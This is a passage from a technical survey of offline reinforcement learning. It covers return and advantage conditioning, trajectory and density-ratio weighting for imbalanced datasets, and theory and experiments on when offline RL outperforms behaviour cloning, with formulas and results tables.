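Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that outcome conditioning works under three conditions. From every starting state, a share of at least $\alpha$ of the recorded trajectories must achieve the requested return. Each step must have its usual outcome except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The request must also fall by each reward received, as it does in Decision Transformer. With unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1, the return over $H$ steps then falls short of the request by at most

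$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

For ten steps, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible return of 10. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the limit is 12, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the possible return. In a fully deterministic environment the shortfall is zero, so requesting the best possible return yields an optimal policy if the data contain that return.

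That last condition is hard to meet. In the earlier ten-step task, only about one trajectory in 30 billion achieves the highest return, even though the individual steps are common enough for pessimistic value learning to work.

Unlimited data would not always help either, because outcome conditioning cannot in general stitch parts of different trajectories into a better one. Suppose some trajectories start at A, move at random to either B or a dead end, and always finish with a return of 0. Others start at B and finish with a return of 1. From A, both moves have always led to 0, so no requested return will direct the policy to B. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this inability to stitch the central limitation of these methods.

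Brandfonbrener and colleagues also found that Decision Transformer, which uses conditioning, beat both IQL and TD3+BC on a robotic-hand dataset with only 25 human demonstrations. The demonstrations were good but imperfect, and covered too few states for reliable value learning.

### Removing luck from the request

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves that a policy can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no information about the chance events along the way. A single trajectory's return usually doesn't meet this condition, because a high return suggests good luck, but the average return over all trajectories with the same behaviour does.

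Their method, ESPER, estimates such averages in three stages:

1. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters, while another tries to predict each next state from the history and the cluster. The first network learns to make that prediction harder, which removes information about luck from the clusters. It must also make the recorded actions easier to predict, so that the clusters still distinguish between ways of behaving.
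2. A third network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy trains as before, but with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In both gambling examples, ideal clusters would separate the two actions and give them averages of 0.9 and 0.1. A request for 0.9 would then select the right action, even in the example where no request worked well before.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a three-action gambling task and a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The best possible score on both is at most 1.

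| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Return conditioning did no better with all five million steps of the 2048 data than with 5 per cent of them, which is what the theory predicts. ESPER's weakness is its clustering stage, which needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment and is sensitive to training settings.

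### Requests beyond anything in the data

Asking a network for a higher return than any in its data also requires it to extrapolate. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer could sometimes exceed the best recorded return, as in Seaquest. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested such requests on mostly low-return data from a walking robot. RvS performed best when asked for a return near the best recorded one, and its performance dropped quickly when asked for more, while Decision Transformer's stayed steady.

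They suspected that the transformer was ignoring requests absent from its training data, which it can do because the request is a separate item in the sequence. To test this, they merged the request and the state into one item. Performance then fell when the request was high, as it had with RvS.

Their remedy has two parts. The program samples high-return trajectories more often during training, and RvS also gets a regulariser, an extra penalty that makes it respond sensibly to excessive requests. For trajectories in the top 5 per cent by return, the program adds a random amount $\eta$ to the return and penalises the policy for changing its action:

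$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(a_t - \pi(s_t,\, g_t + \eta)\big)^2\Big]$$

RvS divides the raised return by the number of steps remaining. The added amount $\eta$ always brings the trajectory's total to at least the highest in the dataset. If the best recorded return is 3,000 and a trajectory earned 2,900, the policy must still copy that trajectory when the request is 3,000 or more.

The two parts together improved RvS by 18 per cent on D4RL's walking robots, and sampling alone improved Decision Transformer by 8 per cent, without tuning the requested return for each task. The regulariser is a policy constraint that applies only to high requests. When the requested return is impossible, the model behaves something like the best recorded examples, but it still cannot achieve that return. The regulariser also does not correct for recorded returns that came from luck.

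### Conditioning on advantage

Another way to correct for luck is to condition on an action's advantage instead of the return, as Pang and colleagues do with binary labels for good and bad actions. In the first gambling example, the average reward in the data is 0.5, so the safe action has an advantage of +0.4 and the gamble −0.4. A winning gamble gets the same negative label as a losing one, because the critic averages over both. Asking the model for a positive advantage therefore selects the safe action.

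In longer tasks, the labels also apply to single actions, so a good action in a poor trajectory can get a positive label. But the labels are only as accurate as the critic, so the lucky action C in the 100-record example still gets a positive label.

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a new policy multiplies the old policy's probabilities by any non-negative function that never decreases as the advantage rises, its expected return is at least as high as the old policy's. In each state, the multiplication moves probability towards actions with higher values, so the average value cannot fall. The standard policy-improvement theorem extends this from single states to whole trajectories. The result covers both binary labels and exponential weights, provided that the advantages are correct.

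Their method, CFGRL, also lets the user adjust the strength of the preference after training. It trains one flow-based policy on labelled actions and hides the label 10 per cent of the time, so the network also learns plain cloning. When the policy acts, the program combines the two velocities that carry random noise towards an action:

$$v = (1-w)\,v_{\text{no label}} + w\,v_{\text{positive}}$$

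At $w=0$ this is cloning, and at $w=1$ it is ordinary conditioning. A $w$ above 1 exaggerates the difference between the two velocities. For example, if the cloning velocity is 0.2 and the conditioned velocity is 0.3, $w=3$ gives 0.5. The weight plays the same role as the temperature in weighted cloning, but changing it doesn't require retraining. The user still needs trial runs to find the best value.

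Frans and colleagues compared CFGRL with weighted cloning and methods that follow the critic's gradient, using the same IQL critic throughout. CFGRL had the highest or joint-highest average on 13 of 17 simulated tasks. On one robot-arm task it succeeded 50 per cent of the time, compared with 15.6 per cent for weighted cloning with a similar policy. On a large maze it did worse, at 75 per cent against 98.3 per cent.

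They also applied guidance to goals, which needs no critic. With $w = 3$, success in the largest point maze rose from 4 to 30 per cent. Performance generally improved as $w$ increased but sometimes fell again at high values, probably because the policy had moved too far from the data. With binary labels, the theory doesn't explain why raising $w$ above 1 should help, since 0 and 1 stay the same when raised to any positive power.

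### Advantage conditioning on real robots

$\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence used advantage conditioning to train a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In the training method, RECAP, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and a value network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. RECAP uses these predictions to estimate each action's advantage and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input. When the trained policy is used, its input includes "Advantage: positive".

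Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then practises a task, sometimes with a human operator correcting it, and the researchers retrain the model on everything collected so far, including failures. They always label human corrections as positive. Each round of training is offline, but the robot collects new data between rounds.

The tasks were folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. Amin and colleagues compared the final model with the version they had trained before the robot practised. On espresso and varied laundry, the final model more than doubled successful completions per hour and cut failures by about half. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry. In a separate test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, which the earlier version often failed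 to do. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

These gains come from practice and human feedback as well as from the conditioning. To isolate the effect of conditioning, Amin and colleagues used the same robot data for folding T-shirts and shorts to train one policy with advantage-weighted regression and another with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method. Both completed far fewer items per hour than the conditioned policy, and the weighted policy was slow even when it succeeded. Amin and colleagues argue that weighting wastes data by largely ignoring the weaker actions, whereas conditioning learns from all of them. The comparison covers only one task, and part of the gap may arise because the weighted policy started from a model trained without advantage labels.

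## What happens when good trajectories are rare in the dataset?

Good data often cost more to collect than poor data, so a dataset may contain a few excellent trajectories among many bad ones. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* that this is a serious problem for methods that stay close to the recorded behaviour. They describe these methods as "anchored" to the behaviour policy, meaning that the methods can improve on it only so much and produce a mediocre result when it is bad.

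### How poor data hold a learner back

Suppose a good action worth 1 makes up 5 per cent of the records in some state, and a bad action worth 0 makes up the rest. Under a reverse-KL penalty with a temperature of 1, the best policy chooses the good action only 12.5 per cent of the time. With the same values and penalty, it would choose the good action 73 per cent of the time if that action made up half of the records.

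Weakening the penalty would also help. At a temperature of 0.2, the policy chooses the good action 89 per cent of the time even when that action makes up only 5 per cent of the records. But a weaker penalty gives less protection against untried actions with overestimated values. Changing the mix of data makes good recorded actions more common without weakening the penalty on untried ones.

Hong and colleagues extend the argument to pessimistic methods. These are often designed to do at least as well as the behaviour policy, which guarantees little if that policy is bad. This problem applies to CQL, but much less to the lower-confidence-bound rule, whose penalty on a good action doesn't grow with the number of bad records.

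*Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that staying close to the recorded behaviour can be harmful when that behaviour is far from optimal.

### Measuring the room for improvement

To estimate how much a learner could gain from the better trajectories, Hong and colleagues use the return positive-sided variance (RPSV):

$$\mathbb{V}_+[G] = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{G-\bar G,\,0\}^2\big]$$

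Here $G$ is the return of a randomly chosen trajectory and $\bar G$ is the average return. Unlike ordinary variance, RPSV counts only deviations above the average.

Suppose an expert always gets a return of 1, a novice always gets 0, and the expert's trajectories make up a share $p$ of the dataset. The average return is then $p$, and each expert trajectory exceeds it by $1-p$, so the RPSV is $p(1-p)^2$. It is zero if all the data come from one policy, and it peaks at 0.148 when $p = 1/3$.

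RPSV also shrinks when good trajectories become very rare. It falls from 0.045 at $p = 0.05$ to 0.010 at $p = 0.01$, although the gap between the best and the average return is widest there. Hong and colleagues therefore consider RPSV alongside the average return. Among datasets with similarly low averages, their weighting methods helped more when RPSV was higher.

RPSV alone can be a poor guide to how much weighting the trajectories will help. For a hopping robot, a mixture of random data with 5 per cent expert data has an RPSV of 0.0014, lower than the 0.0066 of the ordinary hopper-medium dataset. Yet weighting raised cloning's score from 4 to 97 on the mixture and only from 52 to 56 on hopper-medium.

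Wang, Forbes and colleagues (2026), in *General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity*, found that RPSV-type measures overlap heavily between datasets with different numbers of behaviour policies and different amounts of randomness. Two datasets can therefore score similarly on these measures even though the same algorithm does well on one and badly on the other. The researchers suspect that applying the same degree of pessimism to a whole dataset is part of the problem, and propose a divergence whose shape adapts to the data.

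### Weighting whole trajectories

Return weighting changes how often training draws from each trajectory. Every step of trajectory $i$ gets a weight

$$w_i \propto e^{G_i/\alpha}$$

where $G_i$ is the trajectory's return, rescaled so that the worst in the dataset is 0 and the best is 1. The exponential has the same form as in advantage-weighted regression, but here it selects the training data, so any offline algorithm can use it. The formula comes from maximising the weighted average return plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of the weights. Without the entropy term, all the weight would go to the single best trajectory.

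The table shows how much of the sampling goes to good trajectories if they have a return of 1, the others have a return of 0, and all are equally long.

| Temperature $\alpha$ | 5% of trajectories are good | 1% of trajectories are good |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

Hong and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for IQL and TD3+BC and 0.2 for CQL. In this simple case, weighting with a temperature of 0.1 is almost the same as filtering, except that the cut-off depends on the returns rather than a fixed percentage. A filter that keeps the top 10 per cent of trajectories retains nine bad ones for every good one when 1 per cent are good, and discards four-fifths of the good ones when half are good.

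Advantage weighting replaces the return with the return minus the average expected from the trajectory's starting state. This is meant to avoid favouring trajectories just because they began in an easy position. A simple linear regression on the recorded returns estimates that average.

A program can apply such weights by sampling records in proportion to them or by multiplying each record's loss by its weight, and the two methods are equivalent on average. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a garment-folding robotics competition, uses sampling to avoid loading images that would hardly affect training. It weights individual video frames and caps their advantages at ±2, so the best frame is at most about 55 times as likely to appear as the worst. Under return weighting at a temperature of 0.1, the ratio can reach 22,000. The entry also corrects for the sampling when it trains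 the parts of the network that predict success, which would otherwise overestimate how common success is.

### Results on mostly random data

Hong and colleagues built 32 mixed datasets for four simulated walking robots. In each dataset, 1, 5, 10 or 50 per cent of the data came from a medium or expert policy, and the rest came from a random policy. They trained CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and behaviour cloning on each dataset, with five random seeds.

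Return weighting and advantage weighting both beat ordinary sampling and top-10-per-cent filtering on average for all four algorithms. When 5 to 10 per cent of the data was good, the algorithms with weighting typically performed about as well as they did without it on purely expert data. The two kinds of weighting gave similar results, probably because these robots always start in nearly the same position.

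The individual results for cloning, with expert data as the good part, show how much depends on the mixture:

| Robot and share of expert data | Cloning everything | Cloning the top 10% | Cloning with advantage weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, 1% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Running robot, 5% | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Running robot, 10% | 2 | 77 | 68 |
| Running robot, 50% | 80 | 40 | 92 |
| Hopping robot, 1% | 4 | 3 | 17 |
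| Hopping robot, 5% | 4 | 5 | 97 |
| Hopping robot, 10% | 5 | 6 | 103 |
| Hopping robot, 50% | 4 | 86 | 110 |

For the running robot, the filter worked best when the share of expert data matched the share it kept. For the hopping robot, it failed even at 10 per cent, probably because a hopper acting at random soon falls, so short bad trajectories far outnumber long good ones and still fill most of the top 10 per cent.

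With 1 per cent expert data, weighting did not make cloning perform well. Weighting can make a learner train on the few good records more often, but it cannot supply the missing examples. In a separate analysis, Hong and colleagues found that offline algorithms generally improved as a dataset's average return rose, but only up to a point. They suspect that the datasets with the highest average returns covered too few states and actions.

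On 30 ordinary D4RL datasets, weighting made little overall difference to CQL, IQL or TD3+BC. It did help cloning, which depends entirely on the mix of data. For example, cloning's score on hopper-medium-replay rose from 27 to 72.

The contrast between the mixed and ordinary datasets limits how far the main result applies. Hong and colleagues made their mixtures deliberately extreme. They note that such distributions of returns are uncommon in D4RL, but argue that they may be common in fields such as health care, where good data are expensive. The experiments show that weighting can help with such data, but they do not measure how often real datasets contain mostly random behaviour and a little expert behaviour.

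### Luck and unequal starting points

The theory behind return weighting assumes a deterministic environment, in which a high return must come from good actions. In the 100-record example, the rescaled returns are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. At a temperature of 0.1, C's one lucky record is sampled 94 per cent of the time, and cloning the weighted data earns about 0.32, compared with 0.57 for cloning only the top 10 per cent of records.

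Hong and colleagues acknowledge the problem with a counterexample in which weighting selects a gamble over a safe action with a higher average reward. They also tested weighting with CQL on three simple control tasks in which a random action replaced the chosen one 10 per cent of the time, and weighting still beat ordinary sampling. This test is fairly mild. Small disturbances partly cancel out over a long trajectory, so the return remains a reasonable guide to skill, whereas a single medical outcome may be much noisier.

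Unequal starting points cause a similar error. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Hong, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied this by cutting the mixed trajectories into segments of 10 to 50 steps, which start in many different positions.

Advantage weighting should correct for the starting position, but it had limited success. Its estimates of the expected return come from trajectories that end after different numbers of steps. For example, a good policy with a reward of 1 per step has a return of 10 after ten steps, while a worse policy with a reward of 0.5 per step has a return of 25 after fifty steps. Even a perfect estimate for each starting state would not correct for this difference in length.

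The comparison also matters when a dataset combines tasks of different difficulty. *HarnessMDP* (2026) applies trajectory weighting to the software that controls language-model agents, and it subtracts the average return for each task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and checks its work on 10 of the easy tasks and 90 of the hard ones. Checking raises its success rate from 90 to 95 per cent on easy tasks and from 20 to 40 per cent on hard ones. Yet only 45.5 per cent of the runs with checking succeed, compared with 83 per cent of those without, because most of the runs with checking are on hard tasks.

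At a temperature of 1, weighting by raw success reduces runs with checking from 50 to 42 per cent of the training data. Subtracting each task's average success before weighting instead raises their share to 53 per cent. *HarnessMDP* proves that such reversals can occur, but its analysis covers only the weighted data, not the trained controller's behaviour.

### Density-ratio weighting

In *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, Hong and colleagues give a weight to each recorded step instead of each trajectory. The weight $w(s,a)$ is a density ratio: how often the step would appear in a better dataset, divided by how often it appears in the actual one. Nobody has the better dataset, so neural networks learn the weights by maximising

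$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\underbrace{w(s,a)\,r(s,a)}_{\text{reward}} - \lambda_F\underbrace{\big(w(s')-w(s,a)\big)^2}_{\text{flow conservation}}\Big] - \lambda_K\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}_w,\mathcal{D})}_{\text{closeness to the data}}$$

Here $w(s')$ is the weight of the next state, $\mathcal{D}$ is the original data distribution and $\mathcal{D}_w$ is the weighted one. The first term favours steps with high rewards. By itself, it would ignore the unrewarded steps that lead to a reward.

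The flow-conservation penalty corrects this. When behaviour continues indefinitely, a policy must enter a state as often as it leaves it. If the state next to a goal has a weight of 3 but the step leading into it has a weight of 1, the penalty is $4\lambda_F$. Raising the weight of the earlier step reduces the penalty, and there is then the same reason to raise the weight of the step before that. The KL term keeps the weights from concentrating on a few rare steps.

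Density-ratio weighting applies to single steps, so unlike return and advantage weighting, it does not need complete trajectories. It can also support stitching, which combines parts of different trajectories. Hong and colleagues tested it in a grid of four rooms with 1,000 recorded trajectories, none of them optimal. It closely reproduced the distribution of states and actions that an optimal policy would visit. Filtering and advantage weighting could not, because no single trajectory contained the whole route.

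Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the offline learner. The weights could apply only to the policy constraint, so that the policy stays near the better data while still learning values from the whole dataset. In two tests with CQL, weighting all parts of the training worked slightly better. Hong and colleagues suggest that weighting only the constraint may let the policy exploit inaccurate values in states with little weight. They also found that simply weakening the constraint often performed worse than density-ratio weighting.

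### Where density-ratio weighting helped and where it did not

The experiments covered 72 imbalanced datasets with three random seeds each. Thirty-two contained full trajectories with similar starting points, 32 contained the short segments, and eight were small datasets of only 50,000 steps. The version that Hong and colleagues recommend begins training with advantage-weighted sampling. On the segments, it had the best overall results, but the individual scores vary greatly. These are for CQL with 5 per cent expert data:

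| Robot | No weighting | Advantage weighting | Filtering | Density-ratio weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 12.7 | 29.1 | 8.2 | 102.0 |
| Hopping | 5.2 | 10.3 | 27.7 | 60.0 |
| Running | 29.4 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 1.1 | 3.7 | 85.3 | 0.7 |

Density-ratio weighting was by far the best method for two of the robots and the worst for the other two. It failed on the two-legged walker when trained on short segments, but scored 108.3 there when trained on full trajectories with the same share of expert data.

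It also did no better than advantage weighting or top-10-per-cent filtering with IQL on full trajectories. On the small datasets, it clearly helped CQL but only matched advantage weighting with IQL and TD3+BC.

On ordinary D4RL data, the methods performed about equally overall, but some forms of weighting sharply lowered IQL's scores in the mazes. In one medium-sized maze, IQL scored 72 without weighting, 22 with advantage weighting, 30 with the recommended combination and 0 with filtering. Density-ratio weighting that began from ordinary sampling did much less harm, scoring about 64. Trajectories that never reach the goal can still contain useful parts of a route, and weighting by return means the learner trains on those trajectories less often.

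The new penalties need tuning too. On one hopping dataset, six combinations of $\lambda_F$ and $\lambda_K$ produced CQL scores from 5.3 to 51.7. Hong and colleagues chose their settings by testing policies in the simulator. They also acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee, because no general theory explains how the leading offline algorithms depend on imbalanced data.

### When good data are rare only in some states

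A dataset can also cover some states far better than others. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) models this with a power law, in which the frequency of the $x$-th most common state is proportional to $1/x^\eta$. The most common state appears 100 times as often as the hundredth if $\eta$ is 1, and 10,000 times as often if $\eta$ is 2. The paper focuses on datasets in which the common states contain a mixture of behaviour and the rare ones contain mostly expert behaviour.

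Their example is another grid of four rooms. The recorded controller chooses the correct direction only 10 per cent of the time at the start, rising to 100 per cent near the goal, so the dataset has plenty of poor data from the first room and a little good data from the last. With a pessimism weight of 5, CQL gets out of the first room but makes mistakes in the last. With a weight of 20, it copies the expert correctly in the last room but cannot leave the first. Using one weight for every state causes this problem, and the uneven coverage makes it worse. Weighting trajectories by return would give more weight to those that reach the last room, but the learner would still have to use the same degree of pessimism in every room.

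Prioritised experience replay, a standard remedy from online learning, lowered CQL's performance in a maze test. The method trains more often on steps where the value estimate has a large error, which might seem helpful for neglected states. Jiang and colleagues think it changes the effective behaviour policy throughout training, and the learner cannot collect new experience to correct the resulting errors.

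Their alternative, RB-CQL, finds the ten states most similar to the current one in an additional dataset and gives the network their average along with the current state. It had the best final score on 10 of 12 tasks. In the medium maze, increasing the imbalance reduced ordinary CQL's score from about 60 to 20, while RB-CQL's score fell less. Every method failed on the most imbalanced maze. RB-CQL also had extra information about states, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of retrieval from that of more data.

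Rare behaviour may be necessary even when it does not earn more reward than common behaviour. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) considers robots learning tasks with several parts, some of which people demonstrate more than others. It proves that weighting every record equally makes the robot focus too much on the most common parts, and proposes ways to rebalance the data. A weighting based only on the return of whole trajectories would not correct this imbalance if every demonstration succeeded.

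### Choosing steps instead of trajectories

In *Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation*, Abolfazli, Anand and colleagues (2025) object that trajectory weighting neglects good steps inside low-return trajectories. Their method scores each step by its similarity to a small target dataset from better policies and uses the scores to choose training trajectories. In four simulated environments, it outperformed Hong and colleagues' trajectory weighting with both CQL and IQL. Unlike trajectory weighting, which needs only the recorded returns, the method requires the target dataset.

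*AWLS* (2026) tests weighting itself on robot-hand tasks with good demonstrations. It trains a small network to steer a cloned policy towards actions with higher advantages. Advantage weighting raised the success rate from the cloned policy's 54.0 per cent to 62.2 per cent. Neither equal weights nor the same advantage weights shuffled among the records brought any improvement, so the gain came from matching the weights to the right actions. Keeping only the better half of the demonstrations also helped, but less than keeping all of them and weighting them unequally.

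## When does offline reinforcement learning beat plain copying?

Rewards are clearly useful when most of the recorded behaviour is bad. When an expert produced the data, copying may already do as well as the data allow, and early comparisons of cloning with offline reinforcement learning reached opposite conclusions. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, tried to find out which properties of the task and the data determine which method works better.

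### Comparing the guarantees

Their theory covers tasks in which no trajectory can return more than 1, such as those where a robot succeeds or fails once per attempt. The cloned policy acts at random in states that the data don't contain. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its expected loss compared with the best policy is at most

$$\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{SH}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective length of the task. $C^*$ is the coverage ratio, which is 1 when the data match the optimal policy. The first term is the performance lost by copying behaviour that differs from the optimal policy's, and more data of the same kind won't reduce it. The second is the performance lost by reaching states that are missing from the data.

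For a pessimistic learner, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}} + \frac{C^*SH}{N}$$

With 50 states, an effective length of 100 steps and a million records, the two limits are:

| $C^*$ | Cloning | Pessimistic learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| 1.001 | 0.055 | 0.076 |
| 1.01 | 0.505 | 0.076 |
| 2 | above 1, so no guarantee | 0.11 |

If 1 per cent of the expert's actions are wrong, $C^*$ is roughly 1.01. That is enough to halve cloning's guarantee, because over 100 steps, 63 per cent of trajectories will contain at least one error. The guarantee for pessimistic learning hardly changes.

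Each figure is an upper limit on worst-case loss, and the limit can be high simply because the proof is loose, so the figures don't show which method would do better on a particular task. In the first row, cloning's limit is 15 times lower, yet Rashidinejad and colleagues had already proved that a pessimistic learner's loss also shrinks as $1/N$ on nearly expert data. Cloning's weakness in the lower rows isn't only due to a loose proof, because a clone of flawed data reproduces the flaws however many records there are, though the flaws do little harm on some tasks.

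Kumar and colleagues show that when the data are purely expert ($C^* = 1$), for any offline algorithm there is a task on which it loses at least about $SH/N$. Cloning achieves this limit up to logarithmic factors, so no method can improve on its worst case by more than those factors. The remaining loss comes from states the expert never visited, about which the data give neither cloning nor offline reinforcement learning any information. The theory treats each state separately, so it leaves out neural networks' ability to generalise and the errors they make when they do.

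### Critical states

The worst case may be unlike the tasks people care about. Suppose a robot has to cross a wide hall, pass through a narrow doorway and cross another hall. In the halls, almost any step forward works. The doorway is a critical state, meaning only a few actions there are good enough.

In the halls, where the details don't matter, a learner with value estimates can settle on any step that makes progress, while a clone is still trained to reproduce the expert's exact mix of steps. Kumar and colleagues prove that a policy-constraint method has a guarantee at least as good as cloning's if a trajectory meets only about one critical state on average. On a path along a cliff edge, every state is critical, so the advantage disappears. The proof also assumes enough records of every action in every state, which real expert data would rarely contain.

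### Noisy experts

Suppose one driver always keeps to the centre of the lane. A policy trained to copy that driver has no example to follow if it drifts to the edge of the road. If another driver sometimes swerves, the recordings show both steering back and running off the road. A learner that uses rewards can tell these outcomes apart, whereas a policy trained to copy also learns to swerve.

Kumar and colleagues therefore compare cloning on expert data with pessimistic learning on the same amount of noisy-expert data, meaning data from an expert who makes mistakes. Suppose that every step the optimal policy takes reasonably often makes up at least a share $b$ of the noisy data. The pessimistic learner's loss is then at most

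$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{bN}} + \frac{H}{bN} + \sqrt{b} + \frac{C^*S}{N}$$

This formula no longer multiplies the number of states by the length of the task. With $b = 0.01$, $C^* = 2$ and the same $H$ and $N$ as before, the limit is 0.21 for 50 states and 0.23 for 10,000. For cloning on perfect expert data, the limit is 0.005 for 50 states and 1 for 10,000, and a limit of 1 guarantees nothing. Noisy data therefore give the stronger guarantee in large tasks that an expert's demonstrations cannot cover.

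The paper summarises this as a loss that grows with $\sqrt{H}$ instead of $H$. That summary sets $b$ so low that the limit on the loss exceeds 1, the largest loss possible, so it is better read as describing how the guarantee scales than as predicting the loss.

### Stitching

Value learning can also combine parts of different trajectories when none of them shows the whole task done successfully. In one recording, a robot opens a drawer but drops the cup it was supposed to put inside. In another, the drawer is already open and the robot puts the cup in. The Bellman update gives the open drawer a high value because of the second recording, then passes that value back to the action that opened the drawer in the first.

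A policy that copies both recordings sometimes drops the cup, and one that copies only the successful recording never learns to open the drawer. Joining many pieces of such recordings takes repeated rounds of policy improvement. Kumar and colleagues prove that repeated rounds can do better than a single round when the recorded policy rarely takes the best actions.

### The 2022 experiments

In small grid worlds, cloning did best on optimal data. But pessimistic and constrained learners did much better than cloning when tests started from different positions than the recordings, even though the expert's choice in every state was still optimal.

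Kumar and colleagues then compared cloning with CQL on larger tasks, using three random seeds. The table gives success rates as percentages. The first three tasks use a simulated robot arm, and the rest use the four-legged robot in D4RL's AntMaze.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy-expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
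| Close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| Open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| Medium maze | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| Medium maze, varied starts | 55.2 | 19.0 | 67.0 | – |
| Large maze | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | – |

Without tuning, CQL mostly did no better than cloning, and in the medium maze it did far worse. Kumar and colleagues tuned it without trial runs by watching its Q-values during training. If the values became extremely negative, they treated this as overfitting and applied dropout, which randomly switched off 40 per cent of the units in the Q-network's layers at each training step. If the values stayed fairly stable, they added a regulariser that helps the network use more of its capacity.

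They tuned cloning too, and reported its best checkpoint, the best version saved during training. Finding that checkpoint requires trial runs, so cloning had an advantage it would not have in a purely offline setting.

Across the three robot-arm tasks, the average success rate was 21.7 per cent for cloning, 41.7 for tuned CQL on the same data and 89.5 for CQL on the noisy data. Switching from cloning to CQL therefore added 20 points, and using the noisy data added another 48. A team that can choose what to record may gain more from including mistakes and recoveries than from switching algorithms. Park and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about data with wide coverage.

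The results were less decisive in the medium maze, where the small difference is well within the variation between seeds, and on four robotic-hand tasks with human demonstrations, where tuned CQL scored 78.1, 79.1, 74.1 and 0, while cloning scored 71.0, 86.3, 73.0 and 0. On seven Atari games, however, CQL trained on noisy-expert data clearly beat both cloning of the expert and a method with a single round of policy improvement.

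### Human demonstrations favour copying

The strongest early evidence for copying came from people operating robots. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared cloning with BCQ and CQL on data from machines, from one skilled operator and from six operators of mixed ability. They also tested cloning with a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps. These are some of their success rates in simulation:

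| Data and task | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine data, moving a can | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| One skilled operator, fitting a nut on a rod | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Six operators, fitting a nut on a rod | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| Paired successes and failures, moving a can | 64.0 | 70.0 | 44.7 | 6.0 |

BCQ did best on the machine data, which came from many stages of a reinforcement-learning agent's training. On the human data, both forms of cloning beat BCQ and CQL.

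The most surprising result is in the last row, where BCQ and CQL did worse than plain copying. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and then a failure in which the can ended up outside the bin. The rewards labelled each attempt correctly, so a method that uses them should have easily done better than copying, which treats both kinds of attempt alike.

A lack of memory explains part of this. People's actions depend on earlier steps as well as what they currently see, and a policy or Q-function that receives only the current state cannot represent that dependence. IRIS, which combines memory with value learning, scored 75.3 on the paired data, slightly above cloning with memory. But plain cloning also lacks memory, and it still beat BCQ and CQL on the human data in nearly every test.

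The datasets also had only 200 or 300 demonstrations, which is little evidence for estimating values. CQL scored 1.3 on machine-generated data, which suggests that its settings may have suited these tasks badly whatever the source of the data.

Mandlekar and colleagues also tested whether poor demonstrations do harm. On the nut task, they added 100 demonstrations from the least experienced operators to 100 from the best. Plain cloning fell from 58.7 to 46.7 and BCQ from 32.0 to 15.3, but cloning with memory rose from 66.0 to 73.3. With a suitable model, copying all the data worked better than copying only the best operators' demonstrations. The added demonstrations were more slow and clumsy than wrong, so the result may not extend to data full of failures.

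Copying still requires trial runs. Mandlekar and colleagues tested many checkpoints of each method in simulation and reported the best one. When they instead chose cloning checkpoints by the error on held-out data, or took the last one, performance dropped by 10 to 100 per cent.

### New environments

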